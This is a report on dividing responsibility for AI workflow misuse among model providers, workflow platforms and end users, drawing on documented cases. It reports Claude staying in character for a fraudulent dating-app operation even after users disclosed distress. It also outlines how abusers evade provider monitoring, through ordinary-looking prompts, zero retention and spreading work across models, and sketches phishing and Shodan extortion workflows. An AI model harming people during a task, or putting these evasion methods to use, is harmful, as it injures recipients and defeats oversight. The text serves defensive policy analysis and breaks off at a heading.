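# Dividing responsibility for AI misuse among model providers, agent-builder platforms and end users

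## How a low-code AI workflow is put together and who runs each part

A workflow platform is a service or program that lets people automate a task by joining ready-made blocks on a screen. One block might read a spreadsheet, another send a question to an AI model, and another email the answer to a customer. These platforms are called "low-code" because the blocks hide most of the programming, so an office manager can build in an afternoon what once took a developer. Examples include Zapier, Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents and classes 13 of them as workflow products for business. Almost all of the 30 run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

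Usually no single company runs a whole low-code AI workflow. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as the joint work of the platform and the business customer, neither of which can see or control all of the other's part. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect how the model works. When someone uses a workflow to defraud people or break into computers, it is therefore hard to determine which company should have noticed, which could have stopped it and who should answer for the harm. The answers depend largely on what each company could see and control at the time.

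### The parties and the parts

A model provider runs an AI model and sells access to it. The platform company supplies the workflow's blocks and, often, the computers that run them. The end user is the person or organisation that builds or runs a workflow on the platform, though Staufer and colleagues use the term for people who deal with the finished agent. A recipient is anyone without a platform contract whom the workflow contacts, scans or otherwise affects, such as a person who opens an email it sends or a hospital whose server turns up in its search.

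One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI launched a canvas for building workflows on its own models in October 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* entry, and so became both platform and model provider. A workflow can also involve a separate cloud provider. Businesses can rent Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, in which case Amazon, not Anthropic, processes the data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention* guide.

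A workflow starts with a trigger, which may be a time of day, an incoming message or a webhook. A webhook is a web address that starts the workflow when someone opens it or a program sends data to it. It can also return a page or a file, and Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has caught phishers using n8n's webhooks to deliver malware. Ready-made blocks called connectors come after the trigger and link the workflow to outside services such as email, a database or a scanner.

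Most connectors need an API key, the secret code that identifies the account making and paying for requests to a service. The key for the model can belong to the platform, which buys access and resells it. In own-key use, the end user instead enters a key from its own account with the model provider, so the end user, not the platform, is the provider's customer. Zapier chatbot customers who do this pay OpenAI or Anthropic directly for their usage.

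A hosted workflow runs on the platform company's servers, while a self-hosted one runs on machines that the end user controls and the company cannot see.

### One morning's run

Suppose a small firm sells payroll software to restaurants. Every night the firm refills a Google spreadsheet with 5,000 contacts. A workflow on n8n's hosted service reads the contacts every morning, has a model write a message to each one, and emails the messages. Anyone can copy a very similar workflow from n8n's public library. Khan's template, *Cold email outreach personalized by business with Gmail, Google Sheet and Gemini*, also has the model study each prospect's website. Khan says it takes 20 minutes to set up and can handle thousands of leads.

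The trigger involves only the platform. n8n's servers start the run and log an "execution", the unit n8n bases its prices on. One execution can process thousands of rows, so the firm may pay for one run a day while sending 5,000 emails.

Next the spreadsheet connector presents the firm's Google credentials, and Google returns the rows, so n8n now also has a copy of the list. According to n8n's *Manage your data* guide, execution data includes the data at each block, parameters and variables. n8n deletes it after seven days on the Starter plan and 30 days on the Pro plan, or sooner if too many saved runs accumulate, and the firm can choose not to save successful runs. Zapier generally keeps workflow content longer, for 29 to 69 days in the customer's account and up to four months in backups, according to Zapier's *Data Retention/Deletion/Export* (2026).

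A platform can store this material without looking at it. According to n8n's *Privacy* documentation, the usage statistics the company collects for its own purposes include which types of block connect to which and the domain names of outside services, but not the data flowing between them. On the hosted service, n8n also records what happens on screen while people build workflows, and deletes the recordings after 21 days.

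n8n then sends the model provider a separate request for each of the 5,000 contacts. Each prompt contains, say, the restaurant's name, a few lines from its website and an instruction to write a sales pitch. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, replies and the results of its automated classifiers. If the workflow runs every morning, the logs could hold 150,000 exchanges after a month. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes prompts and replies within 30 days but keeps those that its classifiers flag for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

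Some customers obtain zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep prompts and replies after answering. Zapier has this arrangement with OpenAI for calls on Zapier's own account, though Zapier warns in its *Subprocessors* (2026) list that AI suppliers may retain and review content their systems flag as suspected fraud, malware or child abuse. Anthropic keeps its classifier results even under zero retention. Zero retention matters for a workflow like this one because 5,000 messages may each look harmless. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for such customers judge each interaction by itself, while some harmful intentions become clear only across many.

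On any terms the provider has only what passes through the model. The firm has no need to put the contact's email address in the prompt, and the provider does not learn whether the message went out or how the recipient took it. (If the firm lets the model operate the email connector itself, the address and perhaps the result do pass through.)

The mail service is much better placed on these points because it handles every address and can count messages, bounces and complaints. But the end user can easily replace it. n8n's *Send personalized B2B cold outreach emails with Google Gemini and Gmail*, which closely resembles Khan's template, includes instructions for swapping Gmail for Outlook or another mail server, and Gemini for a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. On Zapier, the end user may never deal with a mail company, since Zapier routes its built-in email block through Mailgun and its text-message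 block through Twilio.

Last, the workflow changes each row in the spreadsheet from "Pending" to "Sent", so only the firm has a complete list of whom it has contacted. The recipient has just the email, and may well have no sign that a model wrote it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default of disclosing that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 agents they studied.

These records also expire at different times. If a recipient complains after three weeks, n8n will already have deleted its record of a Starter customer's run. Under its default terms, OpenAI probably still has the text of the message, but it may not have an address to find it by.

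### The same blocks for another purpose

If the payroll software did not exist, the workflow could still use the same schedule, spreadsheet and connectors. Even the prompt might not need to change, because a request for a friendly pitch with a link to a payment page reads the same whether or not there is anything to buy. Comparing block types would not distinguish the honest firm from the swindler.

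Rebuilding the workflow to find vulnerable systems and threaten their owners takes a little more work, but it still uses stock parts. Shodan is a search engine for devices connected to the internet, run by a separate company with its own accounts and keys. n8n's team publishes a template that looks up a list of watched internet addresses in Shodan every Monday at 5 a.m., compares the open ports (numbered entry points where a computer accepts connections) with those the owner expects, and sends an alert about any unexpected ones. Shodan's *N8N* guide includes a recipe for finding servers with a known security hole and saving the results to a Google spreadsheet. An extortionist would run that search on other people's networks instead of their own, as a security team would, then replace the sales contacts in the workflow with the results and have it send each owner a demand for money.

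Here the content differs. A model provider's classifiers might catch the demand if the model writes it, and Shodan can see what its customer searches for. Abuse can still be detectable when the blocks are identical, but the evidence is in the text, the targets and whether the offer is true, and different companies hold these.

The honest version is not always clearly legitimate either. n8n (2026) forbids unauthorised access and phishing outright, but it forbids unsolicited messages only where they break the applicable law. Whether the payroll firm's emails count as spam could therefore depend on the recipient's country.

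### Four arrangements

What each party can see and stop depends mainly on where the workflow runs and whose model key it uses. The table shows four common arrangements. The fourth uses an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run.

| Arrangement | Model provider | Workflow platform | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with the platform's model key | Sees prompts and replies under the platform's account, often without knowing whose they are. Can refuse a request, or cut off the platform and all its customers. | Holds the workflow, the user's account and the data passing through. Can suspend the user or block its model calls. | Sees its own workflow and results. Can stop the workflow and, on some services, the saving of runs. |
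| Hosted, with own-key use | Sees prompts and replies under the user's own account. Can close that account alone. | Holds the same material as above. Can suspend the user, but cannot close its model account. | As above, and can withdraw the key or change provider. May be able to turn off the platform's content filter. |
| Self-hosted, with a commercial model | Same view and powers as with own-key use. | Gets usage statistics at most, and no workflow content. Has no control of the server; can invoke the contract. | Holds all run records. Can turn off logging, most usage statistics and the workflow itself. |
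| Self-hosted, with an open-weight model on the user's machines | No provider takes part. The model's developer receives no prompts and cannot recall copies. | Same as in the row above. | Holds everything, and can also alter the model. |

In the hosted arrangements, customers who use their own API key are easier for the model provider to investigate and ban, but the platform may filter their content less. When a customer instead uses n8n's *Gateway credits*, a prepaid balance for models and other services, n8n calls the provider under its own account. The provider receives the prompt but not the customer's identity or n8n account details. It can refuse individual requests for fraudulent pitches, but its heaviest sanction would apply to n8n as a whole unless n8n adds a code that distinguishes its users. If the customer uses their own key, the provider can investigate and close that customer's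 account. However, the platform's filter may then be weaker. Zapier, for example, moderates every call to the models it supplies but lets customers turn moderation off when they use their own key.

n8n and Zapier each offer both arrangements, at least on some plans. In its contract terms for AI features, n8n says it provides the platform, while customers connect model providers with their own credentials. A single workflow can also use both arrangements. A Zapier step that normally runs on the customer's key can fall back on Zapier's built-in models when the customer's provider is unavailable, unless an administrator asks Zapier to disable them. If that happens, an investigator would have to look for the prompts under two accounts.

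The platform loses sight of most activity when users host the software themselves. Run records are stored in the user's own database, and n8n advises in its *Manage execution data* guide against keeping more than necessary, to limit storage use. Usage statistics still go to n8n by default, but the server's administrator can turn them off, except for licence and usage counts for paying customers. If n8n has reasonable grounds to believe that a self-hosting customer has seriously broken its rules, it can request an audit on written notice. That might work with an established business, but a fraudster seems very unlikely to cooperate.

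The fourth arrangement also removes the model provider, but the workflow still has to connect to the mail service, the spreadsheet company and Shodan. This arrangement applies only if the user runs the model themselves. Renting an open-weight model on a company's servers makes that company the model provider, so that setup belongs in the third row.

### What counts as misuse

In the chapters that follow, misuse means deliberate harmful use of a workflow by its end user, such as fraud or extortion. The term does not cover the many other problems with workflows that may cause recipients the same harm.

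If the payroll firm picks the wrong spreadsheet column and sends 5,000 restaurants each other's private details, that is an accident. If attackers use a bug in the platform's software to take over its customers' workflows, the cause is a security flaw. In a hijacking, an outsider uses an honest user's workflow to cause harm, for instance with a stolen key or by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model will read. Khan's template is vulnerable to prompt injection because it feeds text from strangers' websites to the model. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents, including Copilot Studio. The documented incidents mostly involved prompt injection in agents that operate a web browser.

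The right division of responsibility may differ among these cases, largely because the end user wants different things in each. Safeguards that the end user controls, such as test runs, daily limits and approval steps, can do a lot to prevent accidents at an honest firm, which will gladly use them, but very little to prevent misuse, because a swindler will turn them off. The platform has to repair flaws in its software, although on a self-hosted server the end user has to install the repair. In a hijacking, closing the account stops the emails but punishes a victim, and an identity check at sign-up would not have helped because the customer is genuine. A company that notices a burst of threatening messages often cannot tell at first which of these cases it is dealing with, so it may have to pause the workflow before it knows whom to blame.

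## What model providers can see and stop

If a model writes the threatening messages, they pass through the provider's computers before anyone receives them. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic an early chance to notice misuse, and both use software and human investigators to look for it. How well this works depends heavily on the kind of misuse. A request for ransomware is suspicious in itself, but a swindler's request for a sales email may look legitimate.

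### From a suspicious request to a closed account

Detection usually starts with classifiers, programs that sort text by the type and level of risk it seems to pose. Anthropic runs them on users' prompts and Claude's replies, before or after the reply is delivered. Checking before delivery can keep malicious code from the person who asked for it, while checking afterward can only help Anthropic find that person's account.

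A single alarming request is weak evidence of misuse, because security staff and students also ask how malware works. OpenAI therefore looks for repetition. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the procedure for GPT-5 and later models, in which software assigns each request a risk level. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's whole organisation from GPT-5.

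The effect of that warning depends on whose API key the workflow uses. If the key belongs to the end user, the email goes to them, so a scammer learns that OpenAI has noticed and may have several days to move elsewhere. If the platform supplies the key, the email goes to the platform, which then has about a week to find the responsible user before all its users lose access to the model.

OpenAI also has narrower measures. It can hold back a reply while it runs further checks, and send nothing if the reply fails them. If the platform labels each request with a safety identifier, a stable code that distinguishes users without naming them, OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI cannot currently lift such a block, and it relies on the platform to stop the blocked user from opening a new account.

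OpenAI introduced the seven-day procedure to keep people from hazardous information, and currently names suspicious biology and chemistry activity as grounds for blocking individual users. Its policies also forbid fraud and spam, but it gives no similar timetable for either.

OpenAI has a separate and potentially faster procedure for hacking. It rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, and rates GPT-5.6 Cyber "High" and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, models with either rating get additional automated monitoring when customers use them through the API. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend access while it reviews the activity. It suspends the whole organisation unless the customer sends safety identifiers, in which case it can suspend only the user concerned, after human review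 and warnings.

In this case, seven days seems to be the length of the suspension, since OpenAI tells customers who need access back sooner to contact support. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these checks and may occasionally flag legitimate security research. The checks do not apply to an extortionist who uses a model without either rating.

Software alone rarely settles who is behind an account. Anthropic's investigators review what the user was doing and how, and identify the person or group where they can. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers and, where relevant, alert governments or other companies. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from the company's own detection tools, outside partners and public sources. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, warns customers that it may detect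 abuse less accurately when no human reviews the material.

### When the provider keeps no prompts

If a customer has zero data retention, the provider can still refuse a request as it arrives, but human investigators cannot go back and read earlier prompts.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described the problem to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could come from the company's own security staff, but seeing them together might help OpenAI recognise an attack in preparation.

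OpenAI partly compensates by adding request-level blocks for zero-retention customers of the models rated High or Critical for cybersecurity. These blocks can interrupt a reply midway. OpenAI also still restricts users or organisations that pass a threshold of suspicious activity. It can therefore count alarms without keeping the text that triggered them, but a count gives an investigator much less evidence for checking a customer's claim that the alarms were false.

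During 2026 the two companies tried different ways to regain the ability to detect misuse across multiple requests. In June Anthropic ended the zero-retention option for its most capable models and began requiring at least 30 days' data retention. It expected customers to dislike the change, but in a risk report quoted by Axios it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

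In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which keeps a customer's prompts and replies on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated systems search related requests for patterns, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the underlying material.

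The two positions have since moved closer together. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will also let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In the meantime, it is offering eligible customers temporary zero retention on Claude Fable 5 and its successors for internal business applications. That wording seems to exclude a workflow platform that resells the model to the public. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

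When a workflow calls a model, the customer with zero retention is often the platform. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. When calls go through Zapier's own account, Zapier therefore has to do much of the investigating that OpenAI would otherwise do. This could work well, because Zapier knows its users.

Model providers struggle to see and stop misuse when the people running a platform are themselves evading the rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell access. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through other companies' zero-retention arrangements.

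### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Anthropic can study the records it does have in bulk. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's automated safeguards or investigators had found each account. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they knew enough about to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, so the 832 are neither a random sample nor a full count of the bans. The matching produced 13,873 observations.

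Most of the activity was preparation. On 560 accounts, or 67.3%, people used Claude to develop malware, a category that also includes custom scripts and tools for managing accounts automatically. On 64.7%, they worked on disguising files or code. Far fewer used Claude once inside a victim's network. Lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others, appeared on 54 accounts, or 6.5%.

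The accounts also became riskier over the year. Guru and colleagues scored each from 0 to 100 by adding the threat the person posed, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. An account can score highly without any known victim, so actual harm did not necessarily grow at the same rate.

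Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also point to a change in what people asked for. Observations of malware development and similar work fell by 12% between the two halves of the year, while searches for user accounts on a network rose by 8.9%. Such searches usually imply that the attacker is already inside. A real shift is plausible, but a classifier newly tuned to catch work inside networks would produce the same pattern.

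A more basic difficulty is that nobody can tell from the accounts Anthropic banned what misuse it missed. Suppose 1,000 people use a model to write malware and another 1,000 use it to write phishing emails. If the provider catches 60% of the first group and 6% of the second, it will ban 660 accounts, 91% of them for malware. Someone who looked only at the bans would conclude that phishing was rare, even though it was as common as malware.

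The accounts studied by Guru and colleagues probably overrepresent misuse that is easy to detect. Malware is easier to recognise from its text than a deceptive email is, and the study included only accounts with detailed activity. On 80% of the accounts, people had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which tends to leave long records of connected work. A workflow that sends the model one short prompt for each row of a spreadsheet leaves much less to analyse. The study shows that Anthropic can catch many people who build hacking tools, but not what proportion it catches. It has little bearing on fraud because it covers only breaches of the company's cyber rules.

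The highest-scoring case was a state-linked spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. The attackers stood out because they had built software around Claude that let it carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Guru and colleagues expect such software to become the main sign of a dangerous user, which makes the finding especially relevant to workflow platforms.

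In the spying campaign, Claude ran the tools, so Anthropic could follow the sequence. In many low-code workflows, the platform's canvas holds the sequence, and the model fills in one block. The provider then sees only that block's text, while the platform sees how the blocks are arranged, which Guru and colleagues consider most telling.

### An extortion ring and a network of dating apps

Individual cases better show how long misuse can last before a provider stops it. One cyber case in the September 2026 report concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic tracks the suspected affiliates as GTG-50014.

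The affiliates used Claude to find login credentials, break into systems and extract data. They also stole AI API keys from the companies they attacked, and used one for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. Those requests would have appeared under the account of an honest customer, who was paying for them. The usual remedy is to cancel the stolen key rather than ban the customer.

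Anthropic does not say what first alerted it, but some of the criminals were careless. One exposed a server's address and the credentials for several services he used, which presumably helped investigators connect his activities. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group, added measures to detect the group if it returned, and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims.

Three weeks is a long time for one of these attacks. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A procedure that allows a customer seven days after a warning could not have prevented that. Blocking individual requests might have. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks requests to its most capable models for activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft.

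All the cyber cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, though criminals may have found the other models good enough.

The fraud case casts more doubt on whether providers can recognise misuse from the text. A China-based studio, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps that promised conversations with real people, but about three in four of the profiles were Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people in about 2.36 million messages. Users bought coins in the app to pay for further matches and messages. The studio paid real people to appear on video calls to convince suspicious users that the profiles were real.

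Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no conversation showed the payments or the false promise of human company. A companion app that tells its customers they are talking to an AI could send very similar prompts. In a few cases, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it kept replying.

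Anthropic does not say what first alerted it to this case either. It says that most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude in China, and that it often disrupts such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. The way the studio obtained access therefore probably helped Anthropic detect it at least as much as anything Claude wrote. The two weeks are the period Anthropic examined, and the apps may have run for much longer. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including those of its employees, and passed information to other AI companies, Apple and Google.

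### AkiraBot and the ordinary marketing prompt

AkiraBot, a spam program that researchers at the security company SentinelOne exposed in 2025, advertised a dubious search-engine optimisation service to small businesses. According to SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, the program copied text from a business's website, had an OpenAI model write a message that mentioned the business, and posted the message through the site's contact form or customer chat. Khan's n8n template does the same with prospects' websites, but delivers the messages through Gmail.

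AkiraBot's instructions to the OpenAI model began, "You are a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages." This was accurate but incomplete. The parts of AkiraBot that an honest marketer would not need, such as tools for getting past the tests websites use to keep out bots, ran outside OpenAI's systems. The model also wrote a different message for each site, which made the messages harder for spam filters to recognise.

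SentinelLABS found versions of the program dating back to September 2024, and each used one of two OpenAI API keys. The program's logs listed more than 420,000 websites as targets and more than 80,000 as successfully spammed. OpenAI disabled a key after SentinelOne shared its research, and said it would disable any associated assets it found. Its statement did not mention any earlier suspicion.

If AkiraBot requested one message for each of the 420,000 sites over six months, it averaged about 2,300 requests a day. The payroll firm in the earlier example sends 5,000. A volume limit low enough for OpenAI to notice AkiraBot sooner would therefore have flagged the payroll firm too.

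SentinelOne's researchers had evidence that OpenAI lacked. They had the program itself, with its tools for getting past websites' defences and its records of which messages had gone through. They could also search the web for the domains it advertised and read complaints from people who had received the spam. For this kind of abuse, an outside report may be the most realistic trigger for a provider to act, and how quickly the provider does so may matter more than its classifiers.

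### What the provider cannot know

Fraudsters sometimes tell the provider what they are doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. The scam involved a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. Social media advertisements led the men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where staff pressed them for ever larger payments. OpenAI compared the organisation to a cold-outreach sales programme.

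The scammers also used ChatGPT as an office assistant, and these requests were more incriminating than the sales language. They had it translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, meaning the sum the scammers hoped to take in the final demand. One user asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

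A more disciplined group would have kept its financial records out of ChatGPT. An automated workflow is also less likely to reveal so much, because it sends the model only what its blocks contain. OpenAI banned the group's ChatGPT accounts, but even with this evidence it could not verify how much the victims had lost.

In another case in the same report, users who were probably in China drafted emails from a supposed consulting firm to American officials and policy analysts. Like the provider in the payroll example, OpenAI could see only the drafts, so it could not determine whether anyone had sent them.

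When the model operates the connectors itself, the provider sees more, but it may still not know whether the user has permission to act. For example, it could see that a workflow was about to scan a particular server, but not whether the server's owner had agreed to the scan.

If an extortionist put other companies' addresses into n8n's Shodan template, the model provider would see addresses and open ports, just as it would for an honest user. The extortionist could also claim to have permission. Permission to scan is agreed between two parties, and it may be recorded only in a contract that neither the provider nor the platform has seen.

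Providers respond to this partly by vetting customers. Anthropic directs security work that could help either attackers or defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Vetting can establish that a customer is a genuine security firm, but not that the firm has permission to scan a particular server. OpenAI leaves that to customers, advising them to check each sensitive action against the approved scope, refuse unauthorised actions and have a human approve doubtful ones.

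Refusing a request also has limited effect when the user has alternatives. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Some weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI learned only from this second request that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. It found matching posts online, though few people had seen them.

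OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that the company was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use more than one AI model. Work spread over several models or accounts is harder to recognise because no single provider or account record contains all of it. The dating-app studio also used other companies' models for images and for suggesting replies to its human staff, so Anthropic's findings mattered to those companies.

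A ban also does not undo what a model has already helped to build. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to write a mass-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system used models on the agency's own machines, so Anthropic could stop the consultant's further work with Claude but not the surveillance. A commercial provider would likewise be unable to stop a fraudster who uses its model to design a workflow and then runs that workflow on an open-weight model.

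### The view across many platforms

Providers reply that they can see patterns in their customers' activity that no one else can. Anthropic points out that a social network typically discovers an influence campaign after the posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see the operators planning it and writing the material. The company also argues that model providers are learning things about real threats that even governments don't know.

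Good evidence supports part of this claim. In one case, about 70 websites with articles in some 20 languages presented themselves as independent local newsrooms. Anthropic traced them to a single operator account and a French advertising agency. A reader of one site, or an editor whose article it had rewritten, would have had little reason to suspect that the others existed. The operation had attracted hardly any real readers when Anthropic removed the account.

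Providers may not be the only ones who see such patterns. OpenAI began investigating a Russian-linked operation in Africa after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. A large mail service has a similarly broad view of spam, since it handles messages from many workflow platforms.

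The providers' advantage also depends on whose API keys are used. If an extortionist enters the same OpenAI key on n8n, on Zapier and in his own program, OpenAI receives all the requests under one account, while n8n and Zapier each see only the requests made through them. If he instead uses OpenAI models that the platforms supply, OpenAI receives his requests under the two platforms' accounts, mixed with those of thousands of other people. Safety identifiers would distinguish him from the other users on each platform, but each platform creates its own identifiers, so OpenAI may be unable to tell that two of them belong to the same person.

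## What hosted workflow platforms can see and stop

A hosted platform sees only its own customers, but it holds most of what each has built, run and sent. A model provider can compare customers across many platforms, but it may see only one block of each workflow.

### The signals in one account

In the payroll firm example, n8n has the workflow and the data from each run, including the number of rows and the restaurants' addresses. It also has the email address the firm signed up with and, once the trial ends, its payment details. If the firm adds a webhook that returns a web page, such as a form for booking a demonstration, n8n serves the page from one of its own web addresses and can count the visitors.

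No other company has all of this. Gmail, for example, handles the finished messages but not the prompt or the web page.

Honest customers also open trial accounts, email strangers and publish web forms, so any one of these signals can be innocent. A combination of them can be much more informative. If someone opened an account, published a page with Microsoft's logo and had 800 visitors, all in one morning, n8n would have good reason to look at the page.

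Even with all these signals, the platform cannot tell whether the payroll software exists. n8n would also have to inspect the customer content it stores to notice the Microsoft logo, which would not appear in its routine usage statistics.

### Phishing pages on n8n

In April 2026 Cisco Talos published an investigation by Sean Gallagher and Omid Mirzaei into emails that abused n8n between October 2025 and March 2026. Anyone could register with n8n at no initial charge and receive a subdomain, which is a web address made up of an account name (Talos lists "monicasue" as one) followed by n8n's domain. This helped the attackers because many businesses use n8n for ordinary work, so email filters tend to trust its addresses.

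In one campaign, attackers sent an email that appeared to share a Microsoft OneDrive folder. The link led to an n8n webhook, which returned a page with a CAPTCHA. When the recipient solved it, a download button appeared. The file came from another server, but the page's code fetched it, so to the browser it seemed to come from n8n. Opening the file installed a modified copy of Datto, a legitimate tool for managing computers remotely. The installer set Datto to keep running, connected it to a relay server, then deleted the other files. A similar campaign used another remote-management tool, ITarian, as a back door. A fake progress bar fell back to zero at the end so that the victim would think the installation had failed.

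Other senders used n8n to find out who opened their emails. They put an invisible image in the message that loaded from an n8n webhook, with the recipient's email address in the link. When the recipient's mail program fetched the image, the sender learned who had opened the email and got some information about the device. Talos shows two examples, a Spanish-language spam email and a message about gift cards. Ordinary marketing software tracks opened emails in much the same way, so n8n would find this use harder to judge than a fake OneDrive folder.

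Someone may have used an AI model to write the emails, but every step that Talos documents in the two uses could run without one, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have had nothing to inspect in those steps. n8n, by contrast, served the pages, so it had the code that fetched the malicious file, a record of each visit and, for the tracked emails, the addresses of the people who opened them. It may not have had the full list of recipients, because Talos does not establish which service sent the emails.

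Talos also reports that about 686% more emails contained n8n webhook links in March 2026 than in January 2025, or nearly eight times as many. That figure includes legitimate emails as well as malicious ones. Talos attributes the rise only partly to abuse, and TechRepublic's *New Phishing Attack Turns n8n Into On-Demand Malware Machine* acknowledges that growing interest in n8n could explain it. If Talos counted 1,000 of these emails in the first month and 7,860 in the last, the increase would be 686% whether 50 or 5,000 of the later emails were malicious. Talos gives neither the number of emails nor the malicious share, so readers can infer very little from the figure about how much phishing passed through n8n.

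### What n8n did

Neither Talos' report nor The Hacker News' coverage of it includes a comment from n8n or mentions whether the company closed the accounts. n8n's acceptable-use policy already banned phishing and unauthorised tracking when Talos published the report.

n8n had also restricted webhook pages before the attacks that Talos describes. Since version 1.103.0, which came out in July 2025, n8n has placed these pages in a sandbox, a frame that limits what they can do in the visitor's browser. n8n's *Respond to Webhook* guide says this protects "the instance users", meaning n8n's customers. A user called StocktonF explains the danger in the forum thread *After updating to 1.103.2 webhook responce node add iframe wrapper*. A webhook page can share a domain with the customer's own n8n account, so a malicious workflow that the customer copied from someone else could steal the customer's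 login session.

The sandbox gives much less protection to someone who receives a phishing email, because it still lets a page run scripts and submit forms. According to a customer's post titled *Workaround*, the sandbox was running on n8n's hosted service in February 2026, while the abuse was continuing.

Even this modest restriction caused trouble for honest customers. Some had workflows that returned plain text, which now arrived wrapped in the frame's code. Another customer, in *Why remove plain html from response webhook node?*, said the change had broken many working web apps and asked n8n to reverse it. n8n exempted responses without web code by the end of July and let self-hosting users turn the sandbox off. A restriction strict enough to stop a fake OneDrive page would probably break many more legitimate pages.

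### Phishing from Google's own address

Google had a fuller view of a similar campaign. In *Phishing Campaign Leverages Trusted Google Cloud Automation Capabilities to Evade Detection*, the security company Check Point describes how attackers abused Google Cloud Application Integration, a workflow service with a block that can send email to any address. Check Point published its findings on 22 December 2025, according to Expert Insights' *Attackers Abuse Google Cloud Automation To Deliver Credible Phishing Emails At Scale*.

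Over 14 days, the attackers sent 9,394 phishing emails to about 3,200 customers. The messages imitated Google's own notices about voicemail or a shared "Q4" file. All came from a genuine Google address, so they passed checks for forged senders. The link in each email opened a page on Google's cloud storage, which forwarded the recipient to a fake CAPTCHA on another Google domain and then to a fake Microsoft login page hosted elsewhere. Nearly half of the affected organisations were in the United States, and manufacturers were the most common target.

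The count presumably covers only emails that Check Point's products encountered, so the whole campaign may have been larger. Those emails averaged about 670 a day, so a limit on volume alone would have worked no better than against AkiraBot. The content was more revealing, since an honest customer seldom needs to send strangers an imitation of a Google notice. Google had the customer's account, the workflow, the recipients and the text, and it hosted the first two pages behind the link.

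Google told Check Point that it had blocked several campaigns that misused the feature, had added protections against this attack and was taking further steps. It stressed that the attackers had abused a workflow tool and had not compromised its infrastructure. Google did not say what the new protections were or whether it had noticed the campaign before Check Point did.

Closing one route may only move attackers to another. In 2026 the security company KnowBe4 reported in *Bypassing the Gatekeepers* that attackers were using six Google services to get past email filters, though it is unclear whether Application Integration was one of them. Talos has also seen phishing pages on Softr.io, a service for building web apps with AI. Talos mentions Zapier as a platform similar to n8n but describes no abuse of it.

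### Identity checks before bulk sending

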